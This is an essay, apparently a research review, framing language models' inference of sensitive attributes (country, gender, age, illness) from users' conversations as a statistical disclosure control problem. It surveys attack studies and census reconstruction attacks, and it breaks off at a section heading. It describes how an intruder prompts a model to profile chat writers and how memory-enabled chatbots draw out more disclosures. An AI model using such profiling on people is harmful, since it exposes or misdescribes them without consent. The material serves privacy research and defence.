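# Inferring Sensitive Personal Attributes from Conversation as a Disclosure Control Problem

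## What disclosure control is and how its terms apply to a conversation

Disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical offices use to limit what anyone can learn about a particular person from the data they release. A national statistical office promises confidentiality when it collects answers about income, health and family life, but it exists to publish useful figures from those answers. These aims conflict because every figure contains some information about the people it describes.

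A similar conflict arises when people talk to AI systems. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease also gives it details about themselves. The language model behind the chatbot can sometimes use these details to work out things the person never stated, such as a home town or an illness. Statisticians have spent about fifty years studying what counts as learning something about a person, who might try to do it, how to measure their chance of success, and what is lost by protecting people's information. Their work applies to conversation to the extent that a conversation resembles the data they built their methods for.

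According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018), the field has no founding paper and grew slowly out of practical problems at statistical offices. It became an academic specialism once researchers had computers that could process large files, offices could distribute detailed data in digital form, and many more organisations held data about individuals. That last change also multiplied the number of possible intruders, the field's word for people who try to learn confidential facts from data. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer caution that disclosure control protects the confidentiality of data, and only indirectly the privacy of people.

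### What offices release, and why removing names is not enough

Government agencies release most of their data in one of three forms, according to the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005). Tables give counts of people or totals of some quantity, such as the turnover of all firms in a region. Microdata files have one row for each person and one column for each variable. Online query systems let users request their own tabulations from a database.

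A table without names can still expose someone. In one of the committee's examples, a table shows how many people in each county receive a benefit and how much they get per month. County D has two recipients, who both get between $40 and $59. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in county D receives the benefit can learn the amount to within $20. US Social Security Administration rules forbid tables that narrow a benefit to a range smaller than $50, so the agency could not publish this one. Merging county D with county C solves the problem, since the combined row has 57 people spread between $20 and $99.

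Query systems add a risk of their own, because two answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If a user asks for a department's total salary and then for the total without its director, the difference is the director's salary.

Individual records are the most useful of these products and the hardest to protect. Removing names and addresses is not enough, because the remaining details may fit very few people. Duncan and Lambert, in *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, describe a firm that recognises a competitor's record from detailed geography alone. The same happens in prose. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, give the example of a redacted text that still contains the words "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane". Someone with access to a medical directory would have few people to check.

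### Identifiers and confidential attributes

Statisticians therefore sort the columns of a file by what each could reveal. A direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier can identify a person only in combination with others. A confidential attribute is the sensitive fact the intruder wants to learn. The invented file below has one direct identifier (name), three quasi-identifiers (age, job and town) and one confidential attribute (diagnosis).

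| Name | Age | Job | Town | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar Diaz | 58 | Vet | Milford | Depression |
| Anna Berg | 34 | Teacher | Milford | Diabetes |
| Ruth Cole | 34 | Teacher | Milford | Diabetes |
| Jan Novak | 41 | Driver | Eastham | Asthma |
| Piet Ford | 41 | Driver | Eastham | None |

An office can delete the first column and lose almost no useful information, since nobody studies names. It can't delete the next three as easily because, as Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer point out, quasi-identifiers often have high analytical value. A health researcher, for example, wants to know how illness varies with age, work and place. These columns are also the most likely to appear in another file that contains names, and an intruder who has that file can match the two.

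### Three kinds of disclosure

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) uses a three-part definition of disclosure that George Duncan and colleagues published in 1993. Identity disclosure occurs when someone works out which person a record belongs to. Attribute disclosure occurs when released data reveal sensitive information about a person. Inferential disclosure occurs when released data let someone determine a characteristic of a person more accurately than they otherwise could.

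All three kinds of disclosure can happen in the invented file even after the office deletes the names. An intruder who knows Omar can identify his row because it lists the only 58-year-old vet in Milford. This is identity disclosure, and the row also reveals his depression. An intruder who knows Anna finds two matching rows and cannot tell which is hers. Both list diabetes, so the intruder still learns her diagnosis, which is attribute disclosure. Jan also has two matching rows, one with asthma and one without. If one adult in ten has asthma, the file raises the intruder's estimate for Jan from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. This is inferential disclosure, and the intruder may still guess wrong.

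Duncan and Lambert trace the third idea to work by the statistician Tore Dalenius in 1974. It is by far the broadest of the three, and many agencies leave it out of their rules. The committee's 2005 report gives the example of a survey in which income is closely correlated with the purchase price of a home. House prices are typically public, so a reader could use the published relationship to estimate a particular owner's income. The report gives two reasons why some agencies accept this kind of inference. First, the purpose of statistics is to let people draw inferences, and an office that treated every inference as a disclosure would publish very little. Second, inferences from statistical data describe how groups behave, so they often predict individuals badly. The second reason holds only if the predictions are poor, and the committee makes an exception for unusually close statistical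 relationships.

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer say that some writers call a disclosure "attribute" when it is certain and "inferential" when it is probable. They consider this "a false distinction" because every such attribution is subject to error. In Omar's case, if the file is a sample, the record may belong to another vet aged 58 in Milford, and Omar may not be in the file at all. The diagnosis may also be a recording mistake. An intruder who seems to have read Omar's diagnosis in the file has therefore only made a good estimate of it.

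The objection undermines the contrast between certain and probable, but not the other element in the 1993 definition, the comparison with what the intruder could have known anyway. That comparison matters a great deal when the intruder is a model that guesses well about everyone, so both terms are worth keeping. From here on, attribute disclosure means that someone learns a confidential fact about a particular person from the data, even without finding that person's record. A sufficiently good estimate counts as learning. Inferential disclosure means the gain in accuracy over the baseline, which is how well an intruder could guess without the person's own text.

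This is close to current European usage. In the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) recognise only identity and attribute disclosure, and they count estimated values as attribute disclosure. Older American texts define attribute disclosure more narrowly. Duncan and Lambert use the term only for facts that an intruder obtains by linking a record to a person, so Anna's case would not qualify under their definition.

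Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer also note that their field has focused on re-identification, another name for identity disclosure, and paid little attention to attribute disclosure. They call this an oddity and name only two methods for measuring attribute disclosure risk. One of them, for tables of counts, assumes an intruder who already knows some of the people in the table and subtracts them from the counts. If a cell drops to zero, the intruder learns that nobody else in the table has that combination of characteristics. The method calculates how likely an intruder with a given amount of knowledge is to produce such a zero.

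The complaint is fairer for individual records than for tables, where the committee's 2005 report describes attribute disclosure as the main concern of most agencies. For records, offices have had a practical reason to focus on identity, because a row is usually so detailed that anyone who works out whose it is learns something new. They reason that the contents are safe if nobody can tell whose row it is. That reasoning helps little with conversation, where the company that stores the messages often already has the account holder's name but could still learn other things about them.

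### Risk, usefulness and the place of controls

Disclosure control is a discipline because published data have to be useful as well as safe. If secrecy were the only goal, a statistical office could publish nothing and bring the risk to zero. Hundepool and colleagues plot disclosure risk against usefulness, with options ranging from publishing nothing, which is lowest on both, to publishing the original data, which is highest on both. The office sets the maximum risk it will tolerate, then looks for the method that keeps the data most useful within that limit.

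Usefulness is the less well understood of the two axes. Offices often do not know what users will do with a file, so they compare the protected version with the original and report how much has changed. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer object that this measure is only relative. Losing half the information may do no harm to a file that holds a great deal of it, but may ruin a file that holds little.

Some disclosure control methods reduce detail while leaving the rest true. Suppression removes a value, and generalisation replaces a precise value with a broader one, such as a town with a region. Other methods introduce deliberate errors, for instance by adding random noise to incomes or swapping values between records. Statistical agencies have traditionally applied a method first, then measured the remaining risk and repeated the process if the risk was too high. Computer scientists prefer to fix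 a guarantee in advance. Two common guarantees are k-anonymity and differential privacy. Under k-anonymity, each combination of quasi-identifiers in a release must appear in at least k records. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

Controls can also apply at different stages. Input control changes the data before an analyst works with them. Output control leaves the data detailed, usually inside a secure laboratory, and checks the results before release. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer consider output control under-researched. They see its rules, such as a minimum number of people behind each published figure, as somewhat arbitrary and justified mainly by having held up over time.

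Both kinds have equivalents in a chat system. Software could strip personal details from a message before the model receives it, or check the model's reply before anyone reads it. The trade-off is sharper for input messages than for a statistical file, because removing details can worsen the answer for the same person it protects. For example, a patient who asks about a drug mentions age, weight and other illnesses because the right answer depends on them.

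### Translating the terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat products use one to write replies. A conversation history is all the messages that one person has written to a chat product, and the provider is the company that runs the product and holds the histories. Most terms from statistical disclosure control have some equivalent in this setting, though not always a good one.

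| Term | In official statistics | In conversation with AI | Clean counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One person's row in a file | One person's conversation history | Roughly |
| Variable | A column that the office defined in advance | Anything that the text states or implies | **No** |
| Quasi-identifier and confidential attribute | Usually separate columns | Often the same sentence | **No** |
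| Release | The office publishes a table, a file or an answer to a query | Someone other than the writer gets the history, or what a model infers from it | Roughly |
| Custodian | The statistical office | The provider | Roughly |
| Intruder | A user of the released data | Anyone who tries to learn confidential facts from the history, possibly the provider itself | Roughly |

The custodian's row pairs two parties that differ in standing. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer observe that statistical offices were once among the few bodies that explicitly gathered data on citizens, and that people trusted them because of their legal status. They believe nobody can take such trust for granted now that so many organisations collect personal data.

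A more basic difficulty is that a conversation has no list of variables. A statistical office knows what its file contains because it wrote the questions. In the process described in sdcTools' *Microdata*, the online version of the European handbook's chapter on individual records, staff go through the questionnaire to find the identifying and confidential variables, then assess the risk. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), which sets out a way to test software that anonymises documents, argues that no fixed set of categories can cover the quasi-identifiers in a text, so any element of it may matter. US rules for health data use a list of 18 types of identifier, which the paper describes as far from complete.

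To count what a conversation reveals, researchers have to supply their own list of attributes. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) uses a list of 21. A model reads each conversation and lists up to three candidate values for each attribute, and the researchers count how many of the 21 the conversation expresses. The attributes serve much like columns in a table and make conversations comparable, but the count leaves out any revealing detail that fits none of them.

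Statisticians already know a milder form of the overlap between identifying and confidential facts. Hundepool and colleagues acknowledge that the division is somewhat arbitrary and note that religion may be both in some societies. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment*, guidance for researchers who share data, lists unusual health conditions as indirect identifiers, alongside specialised professions and verbatim text. In a data file, though, statisticians can usually blur the age column and leave the diagnosis column alone. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "Now that my dialysis is on Saturdays I can't referee the under-nines." The sentence reveals serious kidney disease, and many parents in a small town could tell from it who the writer is. The word "dialysis" both reveals the illness and helps identify the writer, so an editor who wants to hide the writer but keep the illness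 for medical research can't blur one separately from the other.

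## How a model gets from conversation to a personal attribute, and how often it is right

The dialysis sentence names an illness outright. Most messages to a chatbot are less direct, so a reader has to combine several to learn much about the writer.

Over a month, a hypothetical user asks a chatbot to reword an email to a letting agent about mould, to plan a week of dinners for one adult and two children on £30, and to suggest half-term outings that fit around night shifts. The user never mentions a country, an income or a partner. But the pound sign, the spelling of "mould" and the words "letting agent" and "half-term" point to Britain. The budget suggests a low income, and the dinners suggest a single parent. The night shifts make some jobs, such as nurse or warehouse picker, more likely.

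An intruder gets these guesses by putting the messages into a language model's prompt (its input text) with an instruction to name the writer's country, income and job. During training, the model processed a great deal of text in which "half-term" appeared near mentions of British schools and towns, so the word makes "United Kingdom" a more probable answer for the country. Every other cue shifts the probabilities too. The model then writes its best guess or a ranked list. It can also give reasons, but these are generated text too and may not match what drove the guess. The intruder needs no database to search and no examples of people with known attributes.

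A single rare cue can be nearly enough to infer an attribute. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. More often, each cue only makes an attribute more likely, as mentioning night shifts makes it more likely that someone is a nurse.

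A model can even draw on a user's refusal to answer when it infers an attribute. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated long-running conversations between users and a support chatbot in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than insured ones, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered".

People are bad at noticing what they give away. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

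### Counting correct guesses

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, state the task formally. In slightly simpler notation, each person *u* has written a text *t(u)* and has a list of true attribute values, *y(u)* = (*y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₖ). The model receives a prompt that contains *t(u)* and returns a list of guesses, *g(u)* = (*g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₖ). Accuracy is the share of guesses that match:

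accuracy = (number of person–attribute pairs where the guess equals the true value) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

Suppose the true values for Anna Berg, from the invented file, are (34, teacher, Milford) and the model answers (34, nurse, Milford), getting two of the three attributes right. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess for each attribute, while top-3 accuracy counts a success if any of its first three guesses is correct.

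Accuracy varies widely between attributes, which an average across them does not show. On synthetic online comments, Yan and colleagues found that Llama 2, a small model from 2023, got gender right 79 per cent of the time and location 74 per cent, but age only 36 per cent and education 16 per cent. Some of this gap is due to chance, since random guessing between two genders is right half the time.

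Researchers using the formula must also decide which pairs to test and what to do when the model answers that it cannot tell. Both decisions matter a great deal in the studies below.

### Reddit profiles in 2023

Staab and colleagues carried out the first broad test of this kind. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and asked nine models to infer eight attributes of each user: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that models made these inferences at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times faster.

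The 85 per cent figure covers only attributes that a human reader could work out from the comments, though people often quote it as the chance that a model can work out a given fact about a given Reddit user. The researchers had no survey answers to check against, so they labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments, which came from 381 forums they chose as likely to contain personal details. They also rated each label for difficulty from 1 to 5, and 872 of the 1,184 labels fell into the two easiest levels.

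The 85 per cent figure therefore measures how often a model agrees with a careful human reader about facts that such a reader can find. Even so, the models had less information than the labellers, who could see the forum names and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The models also save labour. Reading the profiles took the researchers about 112 hours, which would deter most intruders from profiling thousands of people by hand.

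### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, checked guesses made from real chatbot conversations against what people said about themselves in a survey. They paid people through a crowdworking site to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and report their age bracket, gender and country. The final sample had 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

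The researchers kept only the users' own messages. They used Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024 that anyone can download and run, to flag messages in which users described themselves, such as "I am 25" or "As a mother". They deleted these messages, then gave the rest of each history to the same model and asked it to infer the three attributes.

They report the results as weighted F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is easiest to explain with the figures for gender. The model labelled 237 people as women, and 181 of them were. That is a precision of 0.76, precision being the share of a label's uses that are correct. The sample contained 360 women, so the model found half of them, a recall of 0.50. F1 combines the two numbers:

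F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. The weighted F1 for gender, which is the average of these scores weighted by group size, is 0.76.

The table compares the model with two alternatives. The majority guess is always the largest group in the sample (India, men, and ages 25 to 34). The trained classifier is a conventional statistical program trained on the donors' histories and survey answers.

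| Attribute | Model, weighted F1 | Trained classifier, weighted F1 | Majority guess, weighted F1 | Model, share correct | Majority guess, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

The model's lead over the majority guess depends on the score, as the last two columns show. The majority guess does badly on weighted F1 because it scores zero for every group except the largest. On accuracy, the model beats it by 38 percentage points for country, but only 12 for age and 10 for gender. Whether a 10-point lead counts as disclosure depends on how disclosure is defined, which the next section discusses. On age, the model was only slightly better than the trained classifier, but it needed no labelled histories, while the classifier needed hundreds for training.

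Zaman and Garimella also measured how much text the model needed. They repeated the test on the first 5 per cent of each history, then the first 10 per cent, and so on. For each person, they looked for the point from which the guess stayed right. The median was 5 per cent, the shortest portion they tried, for gender and country, and 70 per cent for age. For someone with 1,000 messages, 5 per cent is 50.

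These medians overstate the risk because they leave out everyone whom the model got wrong on the full history. Across the whole sample, the model identified gender correctly for 73 per cent of people from the first 5 per cent of their messages, and for 76 per cent from all of them. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 59 to 81 per cent for country and from 43 to 52 per cent for age. More text did not always help, as the model placed 94 per cent of Brazilians correctly from a quarter of their messages but only 81 per cent from all of them.

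### Conversations compared with searches and videos

In India, 212 of the donors also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. The researchers ran the same test on each type of record, replacing country with four new attributes. The scores are again weighted F1.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
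| Education | **0.78** | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Vote in 2024 | **0.52** | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.72 | **0.83** | 0.75 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | **0.62** |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | **0.90** |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting. Searches did better on income, and also on religion, since people look up prayers and rituals directly. Several of the differences are small for a sample of 212.

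The high scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Of the 212 donors, 174 were men, so always answering "male" would score about 0.74 on gender. If four in five donors were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71 on religion, the same as the model's score from ChatGPT histories. The comparison between records is more reliable than the scores, because all four records come from the same people. It suggests that chat histories are about as revealing as the search histories that advertisers have used for two decades.

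### Stereotypes and whom the model gets wrong

In the four-country sample, the model was wrong much more often about some groups than others. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It named the right country for 95 per cent of Indians but only 53 per cent of Pakistanis.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model gave for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took technical topics such as Linux or cybersecurity as signs of a man, technical skill as a sign of someone in the West, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. At least three of these stereotypes could mislead the model about a woman in Lagos who asks for help with server software in good English. The pattern of errors also suggests that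 the model relies on these stereotypes, and it is stronger evidence than the explanations, which may not reflect what produced the guesses.

Zaman and Garimella overstate one part of this pattern. In places they write that the model mistook about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. This can't be right, because by their own counts the model gave 140 people from those two countries a wrong or unusable answer but named the United States or Britain only 113 times in the whole sample. The model's precision for India implies that it also placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India.

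Stereotypes of this kind are statistical inferences about groups. US statistical agencies have tolerated such inferences partly because they often predict individuals badly. That reasoning holds here for women in technical work and for older users, but it is weaker for people who match the stereotype. The model identified 89 per cent of men correctly, and its usual method of guessing "male" was right for most of them. Zaman and Garimella conclude that the model harms some people by exposing them and others by misdescribing them. An advertiser or employer cannot tell from the guess alone which has happened.

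### How much the filter left in

Zaman and Garimella present their results as what a model can recover after anonymisation, but their account of what they removed is inconsistent. The introduction describes software that removes named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). In the methods section, the same software is used to count disclosures, and only in English messages, while the Llama filter alone determines which messages are deleted. The discussion again refers to an entity filter.

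Parts of the task were easy if the names stayed in. A request for "a good plumber in Lagos" reveals the country, and a job application signed "Priya" reveals the gender. The instructions for the Llama filter list age, gender, family role, religion and background to flag, but not place of residence. About 11 per cent of the messages it flagged concerned location and mobility, so it caught some statements of this kind, but it may have missed many others.

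The researchers argue that using the same model as both filter and intruder makes the test fair, because every clue the model used had already passed its own filter. But the filter checked single messages for self-description, while the researchers later prompted the model to use everything in the history. A message without self-description could therefore pass the filter and still contain a clue such as a street name.

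Language also complicates the country result. Most of the world's Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, so a model can usually place a Brazilian correctly from the language alone. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that these guesses rely on Portuguese. The 0.86 for country therefore shows that a history filtered in this way still reveals where its writer lives, but it is little evidence that a model can use subtle cues. Leftover names and language help least with age, and on age the model did little better than a conventional classifier.

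The donors were also younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. This could make the typical donor's attributes easier to guess, and it leaves few older people to test the model on.

### Health

That study did not cover illness, the attribute many people would most want to keep private. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* comes closer, though it used simulated people. The researchers drew 240 profiles from a US health survey, 80 at each of three levels of psychological distress. Claude, Anthropic's model, played each person in a chat about how they were feeling, with instructions to treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot and, in a separate step, read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes.

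The model offered a value for 43 per cent of the attributes. For those, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Across all attributes, including those it left blank, it got 33 per cent right on the first guess and 41 per cent within three. The same experiment can therefore be reported as 94 per cent or 33 per cent accurate, depending on whether blanks are counted and how many guesses are allowed.

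The model found evidence of mental illness in 234 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 95 per cent of those. In the worst case for privacy, it correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes within three guesses. Together they described a 43-year-old married mother with anxiety and depression, a master's degree and a clinical job in a hospital. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and the simulated person's level of distress made almost no difference.

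Three features of the study's design push the health figures up. The distress scale has only three levels, so three guesses can cover every possible answer. The conversations are about mental health, which makes a mental health condition a natural guess. And the simulated people talked about their conditions more than real people do. The researchers compared the simulated chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine of the 21 attributes on average, but different ones. The severity of a person's depression came up in 86 per cent of the simulated chats and 27 per cent of the real sessions, while the person's sex came up in 25 per cent of the simulated chats and 86 per cent of the real sessions. Real conversations may therefore reveal less about a person's illness and more about who the person is.

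The study also counts an attribute as exposed whether the person stated it or only hinted at it, so it doesn't separate reading from inferring. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests inference more cleanly, using messages that an AI assistant writes to other people on a user's behalf. The assistant received a made-up user's stored history, including three records that pointed to a secret such as diabetes, pregnancy, insomnia, a religion or money trouble. It then handled a routine request, such as booking a hotel. A second model read only the request and the assistant's reply, and guessed the user's secret.

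When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the medical condition in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A separate model could still work it out within three guesses in 25, 16 and 16 per cent of cases respectively. Requests included details that the task did not need: a mini-fridge for medication pointed to diabetes, low-salt meals to high blood pressure, and blackout curtains in a quiet room to insomnia.

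To get these percentages, the researchers ran every task again without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which the second model still named the condition. This comparison with a baseline defines inferential disclosure, and few other studies of language models make it so directly. The researchers counted a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the condition, so the risk from a single reply is lower than these percentages.

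### Asking the chatbot about oneself

The studies so far give a finished text to a separate model. A chatbot with long-term memory can also profile its user in the middle of a conversation. Seki and Tahara (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, tried this in a pilot with 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan who had used the service for more than six months. Each user pasted in a prompt for GPT-5.2 to describe them under 18 headings, from name and age to personality. For each heading, the model had to separate what the user had stated from what it had inferred and rate its confidence.

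Users rated about 72 per cent of the inferences 5 or 6 on a six-point scale of correctness. The model's confidence correlated moderately with these ratings. The slower, more deliberate version of GPT-5.2 declined to infer a gender for 6 of the 15 users and a place of origin for 7, but it described the personality and values of all 15.

The accuracy ratings deserve little weight, because users rated the answers themselves and many people will accept a vague, plausible description of their own character. The missing answers are more informative. A model that may answer "not applicable" can skip doubtful cases, which makes its remaining guesses more accurate and each one more useful to an intruder. Zaman and Garimella's model had to choose "male" or "female" for everyone, and it was wrong or gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time.

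### What newer models change

Published measurements lag well behind the models people use. *GraphProfiler* (September 2026), which builds profiles from synthetic comments and Reddit histories, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for its main comparisons. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on synthetic comments, and the models got 71 and 68 per cent of attributes right. Both scores are below the 85 per cent from 2023, but the texts and labels differ too much for this to show a decline.

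The best evidence on newer models comes from Kaneko and colleagues. They took 300 profiles from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, had Claude Sonnet 5 play each person in 80 sessions with a support chatbot, and then inferred 24 attributes from the chatbot's notes. Stronger models recovered more from the same notes. This suggests that Zaman and Garimella's results with Llama 3.3 understate what a current model could do with the same histories, though they note that a commercial model might refuse the request.

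These studies tested older models on real people's histories and the newest models on invented people, so they include no comparable figure for a late-2026 frontier model working on real people's complete histories.

### When people disclose

How much an intruder can learn from part of a history depends on when people reveal things. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, collected about 100,000 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. They used a model to search these for private details, such as names, locations and health conditions. Among the longest conversations, 407 contained a total of 1,182 such details. Of these details, 13 per cent appeared in the first quarter of a conversation and 60 per cent in the last quarter.

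Zaman and Garimella found that messages flagged as containing personal information were spread almost evenly between the first and second halves of donors' histories. Before any filtering, their model flagged 34.5 per cent of the donors' 1.24 million messages. On average, 52 per cent of a person's flagged messages fell in the first half of their history. The median user's first flagged message came 14 per cent of the way through.

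The two results are compatible because Mollaeefar and colleagues looked within single conversations, while a donated history contains many conversations over months or years. If people disclose more towards the end of each long conversation, those disclosures will still be spread across the whole history.

The late peak is also less certain than the even spread. Mollaeefar and colleagues pooled all the details they found, so conversations with more details count for more, whereas Zaman and Garimella gave each person equal weight. In 200 checked cases, the detector was right 77.5 per cent of the time about whether a conversation contained private details, and it missed nearly a third of those that did. People who share a link are also not typical users. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may lower their guard as a conversation goes on, but they also offer a more ordinary explanation,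 that someone drafting a letter may discuss its general content first and supply the name and address at the end.

The timing of messages matters more for some attributes than for others. Guesses about gender barely improved after the first 5 per cent of a history, so deleting later messages would do little to hide a person's gender. But earlier messages may contain no trace of a diagnosis that someone first mentions in the third year.

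The chatbot itself can affect what people disclose and when. Kaneko and colleagues compared a chatbot that could consult notes from earlier sessions with one that could not. Users' opening messages revealed personal details at about the same rate with both versions. After the chatbot had replied, 18.5 per cent of user messages to the version with memory revealed the exact value of an attribute, compared with 12.1 per cent for the version without. The difference came from the chatbot's replies. In one exchange, a user mentioned changing shifts, the chatbot assumed in a later session that the user did shift work, and the user confirmed it and added a new detail, which then went into the notes. In a trial with eight real people, the model inferred more new attributes about every one of them while memory was on, although the researchers had told them not to state any.

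## When a correct guess counts as a disclosure

Zaman and Garimella's model guessed gender correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for always answering "male". Whether it disclosed anyone's gender depends on whether we count its overall accuracy or only the 10-point improvement. Statisticians have disagreed about this kind of choice since the 1970s, and a dispute over the US census led them to argue about it using real data.

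### Three standards

In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, compare three ways to judge a data release. Suppose an intruder wants to know whether a particular person has an illness. In simplified notation, the intruder already has some knowledge *K*, such as the person's age and address, and an office then releases data *R*.

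The absolute standard considers only how sure the intruder ends up:

P(illness | *K*, *R*)

This is the probability that the intruder gives to the illness, knowing *K* and *R*. The before-and-after standard compares it with what the intruder believed before the release:

P(illness | *K*, *R*) compared with P(illness | *K*)

The with-and-without standard compares it with what the intruder would have believed if the office had left this person's record out. If *R*′ is the release without that record, the comparison is:

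P(illness | *K*, *R*) compared with P(illness | *K*, *R*′)

Jarmin and colleagues explain the difference between the standards with a medical analogy. The absolute standard is like a patient's chance of dying within a given number of months. The before-and-after standard is like comparing that chance before and after a treatment. The with-and-without standard is like a clinical trial, which compares patients given the medicine with patients given a placebo.

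Duncan and Lambert quote Tore Dalenius's before-and-after definition, but their own measure is closer to the absolute standard. They consider an office to have protected its data if the intruder remains sufficiently uncertain after the release. This standard is appealing because someone with a secret mostly cares whether other people know it.

A release can fail the absolute standard because of things the intruder already knew. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a neighbour who is already sure of someone's race and marital status. If the census office published only a very rough count of the national population, the neighbour would be just as sure afterwards, so the count would fail an absolute limit although it revealed nothing about anyone.

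### Why a study of smoking could fail

Under the before-and-after standard, the rough count is not a disclosure, because the neighbour's beliefs don't change. But the standard also counts a great deal of ordinary science as disclosure. Jarmin and colleagues use the example of CPS-I, a large American cancer study that ran from the 1950s to the 1970s and established the link between smoking and cancer. Before the study, an insurer who knows that a customer smokes gives him the same cancer risk as everyone else. Afterwards the insurer gives him a higher one and may raise his premium. By the before-and-after standard, the study disclosed something about him and every other smoker, including those who never took part, so an office that applied the standard strictly could not publish the finding.

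The with-and-without standard compares what can be inferred about a person with and without that person's record. If the researchers removed one smoker's record, the link between smoking and cancer would look the same, because it rests on a very large number of other people. A smoker who never took part has no record to remove. His insurance premium may still go up because of that link, and Jarmin and colleagues accept that this can harm him, but they do not count the harm as a breach of confidentiality. The comparison also matches a choice people have, since anyone asked to join a survey can refuse or return a blank form. The standard measures how much worse off they are for having answered.

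One can repair the before-and-after standard by assuming that the intruder already knew the general pattern, so that only what the release adds about the individual counts as a change. But nobody knows the true pattern exactly, including the office that has to do the calculation.

The with-and-without standard can also fail when groups are small. Jarmin and colleagues imagine data showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. They call this a breach because ten people are too few to support a general finding. But if the office left one man out, the data would show cancer in nine men out of nine, and an intruder would probably reach the same conclusion about the tenth, so comparing the two guesses misses the breach. Differential privacy, which rests on the with-and-without idea, covers this case because its limit applies to every change in the output, including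 a count that goes from nine to ten.

### How the census dispute began

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep every answer confidential, whether or not it seems sensitive. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, report that the Bureau released about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many described single blocks, which had 29 residents on average. To protect confidentiality, the Bureau had swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby.

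Bureau staff later tested this protection by attacking their own tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first step with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. Three tables together give the resident's whole record. One shows that he was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For bigger blocks, software searches for a set of records that fits all the tables. The rebuilt records agreed with the confidential ones on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 91.8 per cent of people, with most adult ages grouped into bands of two to five years.

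In the second step, staff matched the rebuilt records to files with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Each match attached a race and ethnicity to a named person. The Bureau decided its old methods were no longer safe and used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Predicting race from names and neighbourhoods

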